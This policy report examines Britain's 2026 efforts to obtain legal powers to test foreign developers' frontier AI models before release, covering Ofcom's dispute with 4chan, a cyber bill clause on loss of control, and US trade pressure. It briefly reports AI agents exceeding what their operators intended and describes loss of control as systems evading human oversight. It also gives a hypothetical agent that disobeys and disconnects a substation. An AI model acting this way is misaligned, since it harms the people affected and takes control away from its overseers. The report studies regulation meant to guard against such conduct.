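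X fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children, without making any finding, to concentrate on illegal content. By 14 October, nine months after the case opened, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. It promised another update before the end of the year. A pre-release test that took this long would be of limited use, though an investigation has to give the company time to defend itself and a routine test does not.

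### 4chan ignores a notice

4chan is an anonymous American message board with no staff, assets or servers in Britain. The Online Safety Act covers a foreign service only if it has "links with the United Kingdom", such as a significant number of British users. Ofcom relied on 4chan's own advertising material, in which 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and said over 7% of its users were British, which would be around 1.4 million people.

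On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for the written assessment of illegal content risks that the Act required the site to prepare. In a second notice, it asked for 4chan's worldwide revenue, which it needed to work out the maximum fine. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) includes extracts from the later American judgment, in which 4chan says Ofcom warned of up to two years in prison. Under the Act, failing to comply with a notice carries only a fine, but lying in the reply, encrypting it to stop Ofcom reading it or destroying the evidence can lead to prison.

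Ofcom issued a provisional decision in August 2025. 4chan objected that Ofcom had not served its papers properly and that the US Constitution protected the site. Two weeks later, 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued in Washington, asking the court to declare the Act unenforceable against them. Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) sets out their constitutional claims, which concerned free speech, unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. The search and self-incrimination claims would be more useful to an AI developer than the free speech claim, since a demand to inspect a model looks more like a search than like censorship.

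The forums also argued that Ofcom should have sent some of its documents through the mutual legal assistance treaty between Britain and the United States. Ofcom disclosed in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had issued 197 section 100 notices to businesses with American addresses by late February 2026, none of them under the treaty. The Supreme Court had pointed the SFO towards treaty channels because Parliament had not given the SFO power to bypass them. The Act gives Ofcom that power, at least as far as a British court is concerned.

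Because the suit was dismissed on grounds of immunity, 4chan gained no protection from future demands and Ofcom gained no right to collect its fines. Earlier in 2026, when Ofcom renewed its demand for the larger fine, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne, had again replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it couldn't recover the money. Byrne took this as an admission of defeat. That goes a little far, because Ofcom can still ask a British court to have the site blocked if 4chan remains available in Britain and in breach of its duties. But the notice had failed to get a document out of an unwilling American company.

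### Drafting a notice that works abroad

If Parliament wanted to let AISI test a model held in California, it could avoid most of these disputes by stating expressly that the power applies to companies, material and tests outside the United Kingdom. The Online Safety Act does this clearly for documents but less clearly for tests.

The law also needs a link with Britain that exists before a model is released. The test "has a significant number of British users" works for a website but not for a model that nobody has used yet. Parliament could instead cover any developer that already supplies AI in Britain or intends to supply the new model there, and extend the duty to every model the developer is preparing to release. A developer with no British business and no plans for any would not be covered.

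Addressing the notice to an undertaking would require the whole Google group to comply, so Google DeepMind in London could not simply answer that an American affiliate had the model. The law should separately cover developers that supply models to other companies' services, because Ofcom's testing power largely misses them.

The notice has to specify the work the developer must do, since a developer asked only for "information" can just send a report. It might require an account for each tester, a version of the model without safeguards, an engineer on call and a promise not to change the model during the test. The law should let officials serve the notice by email, or on a British subsidiary or an appointed representative, so that the developer can't spend months disputing whether it arrived.

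Large fines would matter to developers with British assets. For developers without them, Parliament could let a court keep a model off the British market solely because its developer had not answered the notice. Griffiths asked the Lords committee to consider something similar for services that don't pay Ofcom's fines. He also suggested a lower threshold for urgent court orders and a power for Ofcom to impose temporary measures itself. A developer would want safeguards, including a quick appeal and a rule that AISI ask for no deeper access than the test requires.

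The law should also specify what happens when American law forbids the developer to comply. The Online Safety Act gives a provider a defence to prosecution if it could not reasonably have met the deadline and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. That defence would suit a temporary problem, such as a server failure, better than an indefinite wait for an export licence. Parliament could suspend the duty while the foreign ban lasts, provided the developer keeps the untested model off the British market.

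## Britain's 2026 attempts to legislate for powers over AI developers

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill. It had added a clause about runaway AI agents to a cyber security bill, and ministers were arguing against going much further without other countries. The clause could apply to some foreign developers, but it gives AISI no general right to test a new model before release.

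### The bill that never came

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give AISI more independence from ministers.

No bill appeared the following year. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". This works well enough for a tool that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator can judge it in a hospital, but it works badly for the dangers AISI studies. No regulator supervises the place where someone would use a model to help make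 a nerve agent, so whether the model can do this should be established before release.

### A cyber bill with an "AI-shaped hole"

The government had another suitable bill in progress, the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Ministers introduced it in the Commons in November 2025, and it reached the Lords in June 2026 (UK Parliament, 2025). The bill updates regulations from 2018 that make organisations such as water companies, hospitals and cloud providers protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends them to data centres, to companies that run other organisations' IT, and to suppliers that a regulator designates as critical.

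Backbenchers tried to add AI to the bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP proposed in the Commons, would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. A minister could probably enforce such an order against a data centre in Britain, whoever owned it. But the order would not stop a model running in Virginia or give testers access to it.

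When the Lords first debated the bill on 14 July, members complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in it, according to Howse's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (2026). Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on children's safety online, then tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill covered chatbots. The 2018 regulations apply to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. She proposed adding "an AI product or service" to that list, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). This would have brought many foreign developers under British security and incident-reporting duties, but it would not have required them to submit a model for testing.

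Peers discussed the amendments in committee at the start of September. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that they also wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The government turned the proposals down. A minister's objection was enough to block them, because peers don't vote in this kind of committee and can change a bill only if nobody objects. The peers could still bring them back at the next stage.

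### Ministers change course

The government's position soon became harder to defend. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) described incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported some of them. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could handle had doubled every five months since late 2024.

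A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to ask the AI minister what the government intended. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He had instead published an article in *The Times*, and he enclosed a copy. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

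That range was apparently part of the problem. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, notes that specialists also still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

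On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering changes to the cyber bill to deal with AI cyber attacks and loss of control. He wanted to find ways for organisations to identify and report near misses, and for others to learn from them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as the risk that autonomous systems "evade human oversight". The law at the time allowed Narayan only to advise developers, and the publication quotes his advice: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

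### The clause of 26 October

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it a week later. The clause concerns loss of control of an AI agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that its purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

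Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the same clause would give the government wide freedom to inspect and run tests at AI companies, and to order developers to test their own models, with sanctions for refusing. A developer would have to give officials access to its model if they ran the tests, but would only have to send them a report if it ran the tests itself. Sending a report would be much easier for a developer that is based in California or reluctant to cooperate.

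The clause is aimed at incidents, so a regulator would most naturally use it after something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI agent that schedules repairs for a British electricity network ignores an instruction and disconnects a substation. The regulator might want to see the agent's logs, inspect the systems it ran on and have someone repeat the task in a copy of the network. It would have a much weaker case for examining the developer's next model, which no British company had used, unless the regulations clearly allowed it.

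The bill as introduced set the maximum fine for the most serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the same limit applied to AI, the maximum for a large developer would be above the EU's 3% and well below the Online Safety Act's 10%.

Ministers will settle most of what matters to a foreign developer when they write the later regulations. They must define loss of control, since an agent that deletes a database because it misread an instruction is a less obvious case than one that escapes from its test environment. They must also decide how close an incident has to come to count as a near miss, who carries out the tests and how deep the testers' access goes. AISI is the obvious tester, but it is not one of the regulators that enforce the cyber rules. Given the Supreme Court's KBR ruling, the drafters would also be wise to state expressly that the duties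 cover foreign companies and tests carried out abroad.

Smith complains that Parliament had hardly any time to examine the clause, because the government tabled it at the last stage for substantial amendments. The complaint has some force. The Lords committee that examines powers delegated to ministers had published its report on the bill in July, three months before the clause existed, and MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill in June. Parliament can reject regulations but usually can't amend them, so MPs and peers will have less influence over the details than they would over those of an ordinary bill. The consultation may help, though the government's promise was to consult industry.

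After 26 October, the bill still needed a third reading in the Lords, and the Commons had to agree to the Lords' changes, before it could become law. As of early December, no developer had to comply with the AI duties, because they depend on regulations that ministers had yet to consult on.

### Whether it reaches companies "anywhere"

Smith writes that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". The government presents it as a limited measure about cyber incidents. Both descriptions are defensible, because Smith describes where a company can be and the government describes what the company must do to fall under the law.

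The cyber rules apply to regulated persons, mainly operators of essential services, certain digital and IT companies, data centres and designated critical suppliers. The 2018 regulations already cover large cloud companies based abroad that serve British customers, and require them to nominate a representative in Britain. An AI developer therefore wouldn't be exempt just because it is based in California, but British cyber law had that reach before AI entered the discussion.

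The bill would cover most AI developers, if at all, as critical suppliers. As introduced, it lets a regulator designate a company only if the company supplies a regulated organisation directly, relies on computer systems to do so, and could cause disruption serious enough to affect the economy or daily life.

Whether the law covers a developer therefore depends on how its model reaches Britain:

| How British organisations get the model | Could a regulator designate the developer? |
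|---|---|
| A water company buys an agent directly from a Californian developer to run its pumps | Yes, if a failure could seriously disrupt the water supply |
| A hospital uses the same model through a cloud company | Probably not, because the cloud company is the direct supplier |
| A power company downloads free weights from a Chinese developer | Doubtful, because the two may have no dealings beyond a standard licence |
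| The public subscribes to a chatbot that no essential service uses | No |
| Nobody in Britain can use the model yet | No, unless the regulations extend to new versions of a model already in use |

Smith thinks that an open-weight developer could be a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre built on its model. That seems doubtful, because the developer might argue that it had published a file and supplied nothing to anyone in particular, and a regulator would struggle to show a direct supply. The regulator's case would be stronger if the energy company had paid the developer for support.

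However, the bill lets ministers extend the regime to further activities by regulation. One proposed amendment, in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would require them to review which "strategically important entities" to add. If a future minister classed frontier model development as an essential activity, a developer might fall within the rules even without a contract with a British utility. The government's claim that the power is narrow applies to the regime proposed so far, and a developer's lawyers would be sensible to plan for a wider one.

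Collecting a fine from a company with no British assets would be as hard under this bill as it has been for Ofcom. But the cyber regime gives the government unusually strong power over the customer, because the bill lets ministers direct regulated organisations to take steps for national security, such as isolating a risky system. If the developer of the pump-control agent did not answer a minister, the minister could tell the water company to disconnect the agent. The developer would lose the contract, and perhaps others like it, without the government having to enforce an order in California. The water company would have to run its pumps some other way.

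### What the MPs found in November

Three weeks after the Lords agreed to the clause, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in British law. The second is the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee praises AISI's work but says voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

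Access to a model would not make the public safer if AISI found that its safeguards failed and the developer released it anyway. The committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and controls on the use of models inside a company before release. It evidently did not think the new clause had filled these gaps.

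The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, mainly those of open-weight models. For these models, testing before release matters more than any power used afterwards.

The report is less careful about foreign companies. It says that most of the strongest models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That fairly describes enforcement, but Parliament can still regulate what foreign companies sell in Britain, and the committee's own proposals would make little sense if it could not.

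The committee thinks no single law will be enough. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. It asks the government to publish a strategy and explain in it how these would fit with existing law.

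The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies AI's effects on society, had proposed a regulator in July. Creating one would raise the question of whether the same body should both test companies and punish them, which might be overlooked if Parliament simply gave AISI new powers. Companies that now talk freely to AISI might stop if it could fine them. Parliament could keep AISI as the tester and let a separate regulator demand access on AISI's behalf. But the regulator would need AISI's findings to decide whether to act, so companies would still have a reason to be guarded, though perhaps a weaker one.

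### The spy chief and the business secretary

The argument became public over the weekend of 5 and 6 December. On the Saturday, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told the Doha Forum that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines, and to include open-weight models. She contrasted worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million. The first figure is at least 25,000 times the second, though a testing institute does not need to match the industry's spending on data centres.

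Her comparison with aircraft and medicines supports both sides. Countries require approval before anyone can sell a drug or fly passengers in a new type of plane, and manufacturers accept this even from countries with small markets. But British regulators have arrangements for relying on American approvals instead of repeating all the work, and companies would probably resist much more if every country insisted on its own complete tests. No similar arrangements exist for AI yet, because few governments can test a frontier model well and the American assessments are partly secret.

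Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on the BBC the next day that a legal step would be "counterproductive" if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He added that frontier models come first from the United States and later from China, so no single country could deal with this through its own law.

Business Quarter reports this as opposition to mandatory testing, while Faisal reports it as opposition to a law that would slow AI down. The difference matters because Reynolds's second point is right about slowing development but much weaker about testing. A British ban on training large models would not stop companies in California from training them, but Britain can make testing a condition of sale at home without anyone else's agreement. The EU can already demand access.

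Metreweli and Reynolds may also disagree less than the headlines suggest. She was addressing developers at an international conference and may have had in mind a requirement that many countries would adopt together, whereas Reynolds was objecting to Britain acting alone. But if a developer refused access before any international agreement existed, she would presumably want someone to have the power to require it, and under Reynolds's approach nobody in Britain would have that power.

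### Burnham's compact

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers to start with an international agreement. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that humans had to stay in control of AI, according to the transcript Liam Byrne published (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He quoted a letter sent to him the day before, in which AISI warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though AISI called this highly uncertain. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

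Burnham proposed four principles:

- People should control AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the laboratories.
- Developers should try to get the benefits of AI to people who will use it well and keep dangerous models away from those who won't.

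The third would give much more access than most outside testers get now. An expert working inside a laboratory could observe a model while the company was still training it, and would not have to rely on whichever version the company chose to provide.

Britain wants to build on these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 has a great advantage over Parliament because the United States and China are both members. British law alone can't make a company with no British assets admit independent testers, but if Washington agreed to require this of Californian companies, an American court could enforce the rule, and no export order need block the testing.

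The disadvantage is that the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Either government could dilute the compact or sign it and do little, and the voluntary promises made at Bletchley and Seoul are not an encouraging precedent. Burnham told the MPs that leading companies, including Anthropic, had said that they were worried and that intervention was needed. Byrne was less sure they would accept the consequences, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

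An international agreement would probably need national laws to give it force, so it would not really be an alternative to a British law. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the negotiations end. Passing a testing power first might help him, because other governments could see how it worked, but it might also annoy the government whose agreement he needs most. Burnham's plan to negotiate first avoids that risk but leaves Britain without a testing power for at least another year.

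### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

Reynolds's warning is partly a prediction about how companies behave, and the most relevant figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that studied delays to frontier AI in Britain and the EU. Smith reports that the group found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes this to "regulatory friction".

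Britain does sometimes wait for releases, but the figures show that 93% reached it without a delay, compared with 89% for the EU, which has stricter rules. Even if regulation explained the whole difference, an assumption generous to Reynolds, moving from British rules to European ones would affect about four more releases in every hundred.

But the percentages alone can't show that regulation caused any of the delays. Companies also delay launches because they are short of computing power, want to try a product in a smaller market first, or haven't finished setting up payments and customer support. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and brought it to Britain and the EU together almost three months later. Anthropic opened its Claude website to Britain and the United States in July 2023 but to the EU only in May 2024. Privacy law may well have contributed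 to both delays, but a testing law did not, since neither Britain nor the EU was enforcing one.

The main problem with using the study in this debate is that Britain's 7% arose without any duty to submit models for testing, and the Commission's power to order access began only in August 2026. A comparison published by October could therefore show very little about how such a power affects release dates. Better evidence would come from following the same companies before and after August, checking the reasons they gave for each delay, and separating a week's delay from a model that was never released there. A single percentage for "delayed or withheld" counts the two equally, and it may understate the problem if the few missing models are the most capable.

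Britain had no testing law when it suffered its most serious losses of access in 2026, the export ban in June and the interruption to AISI's testing in September. Those losses had other causes, and Britain's restraint had not prevented them. A law could still make further losses more likely, because a government willing to cut Britain off without provocation might do so more readily if provoked.

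The delay a law caused would depend on when the testing took place. AISI has often tested models before their American release, while the developer was still preparing for launch, so those tests did not necessarily delay anyone. A law that required 20 business days of testing would delay a British launch only if the developer started late, couldn't keep the model stable for that long, or refused. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company short of staff might decide to delay its British launch.

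Reynolds's warning is most convincing for cyber security. Smith gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools in October to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. When attackers elsewhere can use a new model at once, a month without it could harm a British hospital trying to repair its systems. Parliament could reduce that risk by letting vetted security teams use a model while AISI is still testing it, if the developer is willing to supply them.

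## US government opposition to foreign regulation since 2025

A government that wants to test American AI models must also consider how the US government will react. On 21 February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs and other retaliation against countries that treat American companies unfairly. His administration has since used trade, visas and a technology agreement to press other governments over their digital rules. As of early December 2026, it was not known to have punished any government for demanding access to an AI model, but no government was known to have required such access by law.

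### The memorandum of February 2025

In the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), Trump complains that foreign governments have "exerted extraterritorial authority over American companies". His examples include digital services taxes (which several countries charge on large internet companies' local revenue), limits on sending data abroad, and rules that burden American companies more than local ones.

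In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump promises to respond when a foreign tax or rule is discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer money or intellectual property to the foreign government or companies it favours. Officials must also consider any practice that "could require a United States company to jeopardize its intellectual property". The memorandum doesn't mention AI, but an order to hand over model weights or source code would fit that description well, and an order for API access less well.

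The memorandum imposes no penalties itself. In it, Trump told the US Trade Representative (USTR) to decide whether to revive investigations of digital taxes in six countries, including Britain, France and Italy. He told the USTR and the treasury and commerce secretaries to look for harmful regulations in any country, and to investigate whether British or EU rules lead American companies to restrict speech. He also told the Treasury to check whether any country's taxes justified using an old law, never used by any president, that allows the president to double American taxes on that country's citizens and companies.

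The memorandum also ordered a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them. An AI developer could use it to complain about a testing order without suing.

### Tariffs after the Supreme Court's ruling

In 2025 Trump based most of his new tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign threats. He could change those tariffs almost overnight, which made it easy to threaten a country over a digital rule. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump used another law to replace them with a temporary tariff that expired in July.

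The administration now relies more on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The USTR investigates a foreign practice, asks the other government for consultations and invites public comments. If the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, the USTR can impose tariffs, or fees and restrictions on services. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) notes that the law defines commerce to include services and investment, so a rule about chatbots could qualify. An American appeals court upheld large Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods in September 2025, so these tariffs are more legally secure than the emergency tariffs. But an investigation usually takes months, so it would give little immediate help to a developer facing a testing order next week.

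Trump has threatened to use Section 301 over European fines at least twice, first in September 2025, after the European Commission fined Google $3.5 billion (Fortnam 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). That December, the USTR's office named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market and noted that the law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services. The list included Mistral AI, France's leading AI developer, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

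The second threat of a Section 301 case came in July 2026. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 members of Congress had asked for trade investigations. Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

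It is unclear whether the USTR opened that investigation. In November it proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including 15% on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)). But it based the proposal on a separate inquiry into excess manufacturing capacity, begun in March (USTR (2026)). The US and EU had also agreed in 2025 to a 15% tariff ceiling for most European goods, so the proposal looks more like an attempt to restore the tariff the Supreme Court struck down than a punishment for digital rules.

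Brazil is the clearest case in which the USTR went beyond threats. The USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists an inquiry into Brazil's digital trade and electronic payment rules, alongside ethanol, corruption and illegal deforestation. By November 2026 the USTR was consulting on changes to the action it had taken. With so many complaints in one case, it is hard to say how much the digital rules contributed to that action.

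The administration can also offer to lower existing tariffs. In October 2026, Penfrat (2026), a European digital rights campaigner, quoted a Politico report that the US had again refused to lower its tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. The steel tariffs rest on a national security law that the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect.

### Visas, a suspended agreement and Congress

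In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced visa restrictions for foreigners who censor Americans. In December the State Department barred five Europeans. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal and harmful online content, and four leaders of British and German groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of the four, Imran Ahmed, lived in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

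None of the five was a serving official or worked on AI testing. But testers sometimes need to visit a developer in San Francisco, and the ban on Breton shows that an official can be barred from the United States over work done years earlier.

According to press reports at the time, the United States also suspended work that month on its technology agreement with Britain, out of frustration with Britain's digital services tax, online safety rules and food standards. The two governments had signed the agreement in September 2025, during Trump's state visit, and it included a promise to advance the partnership between their AI institutes. The agreement was not legally binding, so the suspension broke no treaty. Joint testing continued, and AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven months later.

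The House Judiciary Committee under Jim Jordan subpoenaed large technology companies in February 2025 for their communications with foreign governments about restricting speech. In July it published a report, drawing on material from a closed Commission workshop, that accused the EU of using the DSA to censor Americans. A committee could similarly subpoena test questions that AISI or the EU AI Office sends to an American developer, and the developer's promise of confidentiality would not bind Congress.

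The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, has pressured the companies directly. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen of them that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy European or British rules might be illegal. A developer could cite this warning to oppose a test that exposed American users' conversations, but most safety tests use prompts written by the testers instead.

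Members of Congress have also proposed laws to shield Americans from foreign regulators. The No Censors on Our Shores Act would bar foreign officials from the country or deport them if they restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. The PROTECT USA Act, which Senator Bill Hagerty introduced in March 2025, would forbid certain American companies to comply with European rules on checking their suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses. It would also stop American courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on such rules. If Congress passed a similar law about AI testing, developers would face the same conflict of laws as under an American export ban.

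Neither bill is known to have become law by early December 2026. The SPEECH Act of 2010, a narrower precedent, stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free speech standards.

### The American case

The administration's main complaint is that foreign rules discriminate against American companies. These companies lead the industry, so rules that apply above a certain size or amount of computing mostly affect them. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the AI Act burdens American developers disproportionately, and that the cost could make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. According to Yicai, Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google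 exceeded 2% of the EU's budget, which is more than many member states contribute.

American officials also object on free speech grounds. They argue that a company facing a fine based on worldwide turnover will apply the strictest country's rules everywhere, so Americans lose speech that their constitution protects. This argument is weak against a test of whether a model can help design a virus, but stronger against some other parts of the AI Act. For example, the Commission's list of systemic risks includes "harmful manipulation" (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*), and people may reasonably disagree about what counts as manipulation.

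The memorandum's security complaint is that foreign rules expose "our sensitive information to potentially hostile foreign regulators". This is probably the most persuasive argument when applied to AI testing, because someone could steal the model weights.

 

The last complaint, which Nagrath makes about the AI Act, is that one country's rules end up binding the world. A website can show different content in different countries, but training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a European demand to change a model could affect Americans too. Britain gave the administration a good example in early 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted backups, reportedly those of users worldwide. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain reportedly issued a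 new order soon afterwards, limited to British users.

### European and British replies

The Commission says its rules apply equally to all companies operating in Europe. The DMA also covers ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the Dutch company Booking, and the AI Act covers Mistral. This is a good answer to the charge that the EU wrote its rules to harm Americans, but not to the complaint about the rules' effects on American companies. Any law on testing frontier models would mostly affect American companies, though, even if legislators had no protectionist motive.

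The charge of discrimination is stronger against South Korea, because no Korean model had reached the threshold for the country's strictest safety duties. According to ITIF (2026), South Korea has also promised in its trade deal not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy. But the maximum fine is about $20,000, which would be a weak reason to start a trade war.

The visa bans drew a sharper response. The European Commission condemned them, and President Macron of France called them intimidation and coercion. The British government said more mildly that every country could set its own visa rules, but that it supported the laws and institutions that keep harmful content off the internet. Since 2023 the EU has also had a law for retaliating against economic coercion, which it has never used but which could restrict American companies' access to its market.

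Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that the European and American systems differ less than US officials suggest. She told Axios in September 2026 that Europe regulates in advance while American rules often come through court cases, and that American states already have hundreds of AI rules (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). Her comparison of court cases with advance regulation works better for social media than for dangerous AI models, because a court case usually begins after someone has been hurt. She did not mention that the US government reviews new models itself, which would have supported her argument.

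According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping allied testers out protects the models less than it seems to.

### Does the pressure work?

Canada's digital services tax is the clearest success for American pressure. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later the Canadian government cancelled it so that the talks could resume. Canadian business groups had long opposed the tax, and the government had always said it preferred an international agreement, but neither fact explains why it gave in the night before companies had to pay. The resumed talks lasted less than four months before Trump broke them off in October over a television advertisement.

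There is much weaker evidence that US pressure led the EU to delay part of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, and the EU agreed. The duty to assess how some of these systems affect fundamental rights, for example, now applies from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission had discussed adjustments to the Act with the Trump administration. American diplomats had also lobbied against the Code of Practice in spring 2025.

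Europe had strong reasons of its own for the delay, however. The technical standards companies needed were late, and the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission also kept the August 2026 start date for its powers over general-purpose models. Those powers matter most to American developers, so a Commission that mainly wanted to please Washington would have postponed them first.

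American pressure probably contributed to the delay of Britain's AI bill, though the government might have taken just as long without it. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. That same month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Reynolds's warning about losing access to frontier models also suggests that ministers worry about how Americans would respond to a law. But the government had not committed to a timetable in July 2024, before Trump's election. It then spent much of 2025 disputing AI and copyright with artists, and in 2026 ministers could not agree on what the rules should cover.

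Pressure has had less effect on the EU's enforcement of existing laws. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed a fine on Google for a few days after its own trade commissioner objected, then imposed it. In August 2026, a month after Trump's latest threat, it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, which brought extra duties. On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, according to EUbusiness' *Meta 'failing to protect users from scam ads', says EU* (2026).

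US pressure may still have softened the Commission's enforcement, but the evidence is weak. The €890 million fine on Google was far below the DMA's maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover. In August the Commission closed a major case against Apple after the company offered app developers new terms. Datta's *L'UE peine à bousculer les géants de la tech* reports doubts about how much difference the law has made. But regulators often settle cases and rarely impose the maximum fine, even without foreign pressure.

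The US government has found it easier to influence American companies than foreign governments. In September 2026, it could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to stop supplying Britain with models to test, so it did not need to persuade Britain to stop testing them.

### Positions on AI testing in late 2026

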